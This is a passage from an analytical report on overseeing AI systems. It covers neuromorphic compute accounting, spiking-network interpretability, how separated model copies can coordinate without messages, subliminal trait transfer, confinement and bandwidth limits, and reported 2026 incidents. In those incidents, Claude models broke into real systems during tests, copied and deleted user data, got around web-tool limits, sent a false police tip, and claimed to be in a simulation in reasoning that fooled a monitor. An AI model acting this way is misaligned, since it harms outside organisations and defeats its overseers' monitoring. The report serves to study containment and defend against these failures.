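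| Inspect | Read the weights once | Read them repeatedly | Measure them, with some error |
| Count computation | Read the operation counters | Count weight updates as well | Estimate from the size and use of the device |

The argument is strongest for analog chips that learn during use. For digital chips, most of the difficulty comes from the learning, and a model that keeps learning on ordinary processors raises the same problem. Kashif and colleagues blur this distinction partly by listing SpiNNaker, a digital machine, among systems that mix analog and digital circuits.

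Their main example, a language model with 3 billion weights that ran on 16 cards with IBM's NorthPole chip, doesn't support the claim about freezing either. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* classes NorthPole as a chip that keeps memory near computation, separately from spiking designs. Engineers had converted an existing model to lower precision and loaded it onto the cards, so there was a fixed set of weights to inspect.

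NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as Nvidia's H100 did in its lowest-latency setting. This shows that a trained model can run efficiently on NorthPole, but the legal thresholds concern training. A regulator could also convert between units, because a digital chip can count how many times it multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result.

A better argument for the gap is that event-driven training might need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. Kashif and colleagues estimate a hundredfold saving for running the model on NorthPole, though nobody measured it directly. If training achieved the same saving, a model that now takes $10^{26}$ operations would take $10^{24}$ and fall below the EU threshold. Kashif and colleagues give no example of such training.

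Current neuromorphic machines are also very slow by this measure. When the 24-chip model reads a prompt, it processes 6,632 tokens a second. Allowing two operations per weight for each token, this comes to at most

$$6{,}632 \times 2 \times 370 \text{ million} \approx 4.9 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 48 times as many. At the same rate per chip, it would take more than 1,300 years to perform $10^{25}$ operations.

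Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators require makers to report the energy used per answer. This could reveal efficient hardware, but it would be a poor measure of danger, since the same model would look less risky on a more efficient chip. Their other proposal is more useful. Many chips can signal when a learning rule changes a weight, so operators could log the share that changed over a given period:

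$$\text{weight-change ratio} = \frac{\text{weights changed}}{\text{all weights}}$$

A sudden rise in the ratio of changed connections to total connections could indicate new learning or tampering, and an operator could then restrict the system. But the ratio doesn't show what changed. On a chip with 120 million connections, changing 10,000 of them would give a ratio of less than 0.01%, even if those connections controlled something important. On a digital chip, an overseer could use saved copies of the weights to see which ones had changed and test the effects.

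### Making spiking networks readable

Spiking networks are harder to interpret than other neural networks because a neuron's response also depends on when its inputs arrived. Researchers have begun to adapt interpretation methods to these networks. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) treats groups of neurons that work together as the units of computation in deep spiking networks. It cites a 2021 method by Kim and Panda that produces visual explanations from the intervals between spikes.

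Another approach is to build the separation into the network. Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, designed a spiking image classifier with a separate pathway for each possible answer. All the pathways receive features from a shared front end, but there are no connections between them, and each one leads to a single output. The training penalty for each image is

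$$\log(\text{total activity}) - \log(\text{activity in the correct pathway})$$

It is zero only if all the activity is in the correct pathway. The team trained the network in ordinary, non-spiking form, then transferred the weights to a simulated spiking network. The table shows the results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The operation counts exclude the front end.

| Network | Accuracy | Spikes per neuron per step | Operations per image |
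|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 91.67% | 0.377 | 6.02 million |
| Fully connected, new penalty | 91.68% | 0.035 | 311,000 |
| Separate pathways, new penalty | 91.68% | 0.045 | 36,000 |

The penalty accounts for the drop in firing, since the fully connected network that used it fired even less than the one with separate pathways. Separating the pathways mainly reduced the number of operations, because each spike went to about a tenth as many neurons. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was also close to that of the fully connected networks. It was 82.7% in the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives about 66%.

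Bazhenov and colleagues describe the network as auditable because an observer can see which pathway produced a decision. But the "shirt" pathway leads only to the answer "shirt", so its activity reveals little beyond the answer and doesn't show which features of the picture mattered. A mistake in the shared front end can also cause errors in every pathway.

The separation is more useful for removal, because deleting one pathway can't alter the calculations in the others, whereas deleting an expert from an MoE model can. Image classification suits this design because each pathway can judge one category by itself. A language model has to combine grammar, facts and reasoning in the same answer, and nobody has shown that pathways this isolated could do so.

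### The largest language models on these chips

The model that Abreu and colleagues put on Loihi 2 has 370 million weights, but its first and last layers, which convert between tokens and vectors, were not on the chips. The original version averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with about 33% for guessing. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this design the only billion-parameter language model deployed on neuromorphic hardware in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, but the measurements they build on come from the 370-million version. For their own work, they project up to 37 times the throughput of a small graphics processor.

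Larger spiking models exist, but they run on other hardware. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two built on graphics processors. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) reports no measurements on a physical neuromorphic chip.

| Language model | Weights | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from Abreu and colleagues | 370 million | 24 Loihi 2 chips | Measured |
| Akida GenAI, from the company BrainChip | About 1.2 billion | Akida chips | Planned |
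| Model derived from IBM's Granite | 3 billion | 16 NorthPole cards | Measured, but not a spiking system |
| SpikingBrain | 7 billion and 76 billion | Graphics processors | Not on neuromorphic chips |

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* says the largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the language models now in wide use, and *SpikeToken* (2026) concludes that neuromorphic hardware isn't ready for large language models. Memory is one of the limits. Abreu and colleagues expected their whole model to need 31 chips, or one for every 12 million weights. At that density, Hala Point would hold about 14 billion weights, although Intel gives its nominal capacity as 128 billion connections. By comparison, GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020.

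## Coordination between separated parts and containment at the boundary

An overseer who has divided a system into experts, modules, cells or chips still needs to know whether the parts can act together and whether the system can affect anything outside it. Parts can act together in three ways. They can send messages over links that the design permits. They can have something in common, such as weights, training or input, that makes them act alike. Or one part can leave something outside the system, such as a file or a web page, that another part finds later.

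| Route | What it can convey | Effect of cutting the links between parts | What else an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages over permitted links | Anything the sender knows, up to the link's capacity | Stops it | Record, limit or alter the traffic |
| Shared origin | How to act in situations that both parts recognise | None | Use different models, training or inputs |
| Traces outside | Anything one part can write and the other can read | None | Restrict and log what each part can write and read |

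Limits on how far and how much information can travel inside a system apply only to the first route.

### Two copies with no link

Suppose a company has two copies of one model check the same 1,000 files for security flaws, in environments with no link between them. Each copy leaves one file unchecked, and a flaw gets through only if both skip the file that contains it. Two unrelated reviewers who each skipped a file at random would skip the same one 1 time in 1,000. To match every time, one would have to tell the other which file to skip, a message of $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits.

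The two copies need no message. If $\pi$ is the policy that both follow, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their inputs, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their choices, then

$$a_1 = \pi(x_1), \qquad a_2 = \pi(x_2), \qquad \text{so} \quad x_1 = x_2 \ \Rightarrow\ a_1 = a_2$$

An overseer watching for messages between the two copies would see none, and cutting every link between them would not change what they do. Neither copy needs evidence that the other exists.

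Randomness weakens the match but doesn't remove it. If each copy independently skips file $k$ with probability $p_k$, they skip the same file with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. When both skip one particular file 80% of the time, this is about 64%, which is 640 times the rate for unrelated reviewers.

Giving the copies different inputs helps only if it removes whatever the policy responds to. Shuffling the files separately for each copy would defeat a policy of skipping the first file on the list, but not a policy of skipping the file that comes first alphabetically. Using models from different developers is more thorough, although they may have learned similar habits from similar data.

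Cutting links does prevent one part from passing on what only that part has learned. Suppose the first copy discovers at noon that a monitor has failed. If it can't reach the second copy through a link or a trace, and the second has no other way to learn of the failure, the second copy's behaviour can't depend on the discovery. Both copies can follow a plan that each works out from what they have in common, but they can't adjust it together in response to news that only one of them gets.

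The overseer can therefore test for a path between the two parts by changing information that only the first part has, keeping everything else the same (including any random numbers), and checking whether the second part behaves differently. If it does, there is a path that the overseer may have missed. If it doesn't, the parts may still act alike because of their shared origin, so the overseer also has to compare their behaviour on the same inputs.

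### A global signal in training

Parts that communicate only locally can still learn from a signal that covers the whole system. The cellular automata that Etcheverry and colleagues trained are a clear case. In the notation used earlier for the update rule, with $m_{i,t}$ for the random mask and $L$ for the error, the gradient for the shared weights $\phi$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \sum_{t}\sum_{i} m_{i,t}\left(\frac{\partial f_\phi[\mathcal{N}(s_{i,t})]}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{i,t+1}}$$

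The last factor measures how a small change in one cell's state would affect the final error, including errors in distant cells that the change reaches later. The sum covers every cell and step, so each adjustment to the rule combines information from all over the grid, even though no cell can read beyond its neighbours while the automaton runs.

Training can in this way fix how the parts coordinate, so that this doesn't have to be computed during a run. In their Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1 automata, Etcheverry and colleagues first used a mechanism that computed each cell's attention to its neighbours from the current states. After training, the attention weights depended only on the neighbours' positions, and replacing the mechanism with fixed weights improved performance.

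The same process can give two parts a private code, like the secret bit $K$ in the earlier example of a monitored link, because gradient descent reinforces any convention that lowers the error, whether or not people can read it. Training the parts separately would avoid this, but they might then work together badly. Roland and colleagues found that separately trained adapters interfered with one another.

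### Subliminal learning

Shared origin can also affect what one model learns from another's output. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

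1. The experimenters instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud, Le and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

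Their theoretical explanation depends on a common starting point. A simplified version goes as follows. Let both models start with weights $\theta$, and let the teacher's trait change its weights by a small amount $\delta$. If the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about $J\delta$. A student that takes one small step of size $\eta$ towards those outputs, by reducing the squared error, changes its own weights by

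$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \quad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher if the trait affects the outputs at all. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the text. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative. The guarantee covers only a single small step, so experiments are needed to measure how far the effect goes in practice.

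Several experiments support the view that this transfer depends on a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models with 7 billion weights, and the largest rise in the six tests was 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that an ability can also pass between models this way. A teacher model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model became better at counting letters by training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

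In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families to examine which shared properties matter. For each pair, they trained many students with different settings, plus control students on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those students.

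| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
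| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared model, but sharing one makes it far stronger. Sharing only the initial weights strengthened the effect in Pythia but not clearly in OLMo. An overseer who uses a different model to avoid the effect can expect to reduce it greatly but not eliminate it.

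Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequencies of its first numbers. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%. An overseer could remove a difference in frequencies by resampling the data. The rest of the signal is harder to filter because it depends on how the numbers fit their context.

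The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA adapters and found that the trait passed on best with medium-sized adapters. In their best run for wolves with Qwen's default opening instruction, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. It named them only 12.9% of the time when the test had no opening instruction. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, which led them to call it an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia when training all the weights, so that description doesn't hold for every model.

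These results matter for separated parts because developers often train one model on another's output. Someone who removes a capability from a model and then trains it on text from the complete model might partly restore that capability, even after deleting every mention of the subject from the text. Checking the trained model may work better than reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes to the model's weights, without access to the training text.

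### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have long studied how to stop a program from leaking private data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives such data to a service program written by someone else. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner or anyone else. The program might store the data where its owner can read it, or encode some of the data in a normal output, such as a bill.

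It might also use a covert channel, which carries information through a mechanism nobody intended for communication. In Lampson's example, one program changes the load on a shared computer and another program detects the change. The two programs have to interpret the changes the same way, and a shared origin can make learned systems do so.

Complete isolation stops a program from leaking data but also prevents it from using anything outside. For a program that needs outside services, Lampson required that any untrusted program it calls be confined too. He also proposed controlling everything that could carry a signal, even if this slowed the program down. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the covert channels.

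### Limits on outgoing data

AI companies can apply a similar limit to all the data that leaves a computer system. Sending $B$ bytes at $r$ bits per second takes

$$t = \frac{8B}{r}$$

The table applies this to a limit of 1 megabit, or a million bits, per second.

| What leaves | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | about 93 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | about 23 days |
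| A software package | 1 megabyte | 8 seconds |
| An instruction | 1 kilobyte | 8 milliseconds |

A limit of one megabit per second would still allow useful work, since it carries about 31,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes per token. But it would also let an instruction out almost instantly. To delay a kilobyte for 93 days, an operator would have to allow only one bit about every 17 minutes. The limit must also apply to the total over all exits, because ten separate connections at a megabit per second each would let the weights out in about nine days rather than 93.

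Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began using such limits in 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, it announced "preliminary" controls on outgoing bandwidth among more than 100 security measures. The controls are meant to slow the theft of model weights enough for security staff to notice unusual traffic and block it. In its report, Anthropic described them as more experimental than the other measures, many of which followed established practice. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network.

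Introducing the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and this improved its ability to detect attacks. According to the report, the company may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The security standard behind these measures was not designed to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

### Where containment failed in 2026

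In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth case, from January. In every case, a model was taking a security test that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

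| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and gained access to a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
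| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task |

Containment failed at the connection to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A model made of sparse circuits, separate modules or strictly local cells would have had the same open connection. A developer could have removed the model's hacking skills beforehand, but the tests were meant to measure those skills. A practical limit on outgoing data would not have helped much either, since a software package can be sent within such a limit in seconds.

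Internal signals might have helped someone notice sooner. A routing record showing heavy use of hacking knowledge would have looked normal because the task required it, so a sign that the model recognised its surroundings as real would have been more useful. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic later tested whether a monitor that read this reasoning would have caught the incident, the monitor accepted the claim. Analyses of the model's activations weakly suggested that its written statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. If locality made such states easier to read, it could improve detection, but only once the model was connected.

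Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, though Anthropic found no sign that agents had coordinated. This resembles the file-checking example, in which two copies skip the same file. The runs had the same weights and the same exercise, and the company had the same name as the exercise's target. Cutting communication between the runs would have made no difference, because each worked alone.

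Finding the incidents took months. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case, which staff found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity. A log kept at the boundary would have made the search easier, since a test meant to have no internet access should produce no outside traffic.

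In two other cases, the boundary failed differently. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment, and Axios reports that they reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by UK AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. The first case called for stronger isolation and the second for limits on what the model could do online, and a check for accidental connections would not have prevented either.

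A milder form of the same difficulty appeared in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or access requirement, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched a description.

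Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This closes the path but makes behaviour on the real internet harder to test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a closed environment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.
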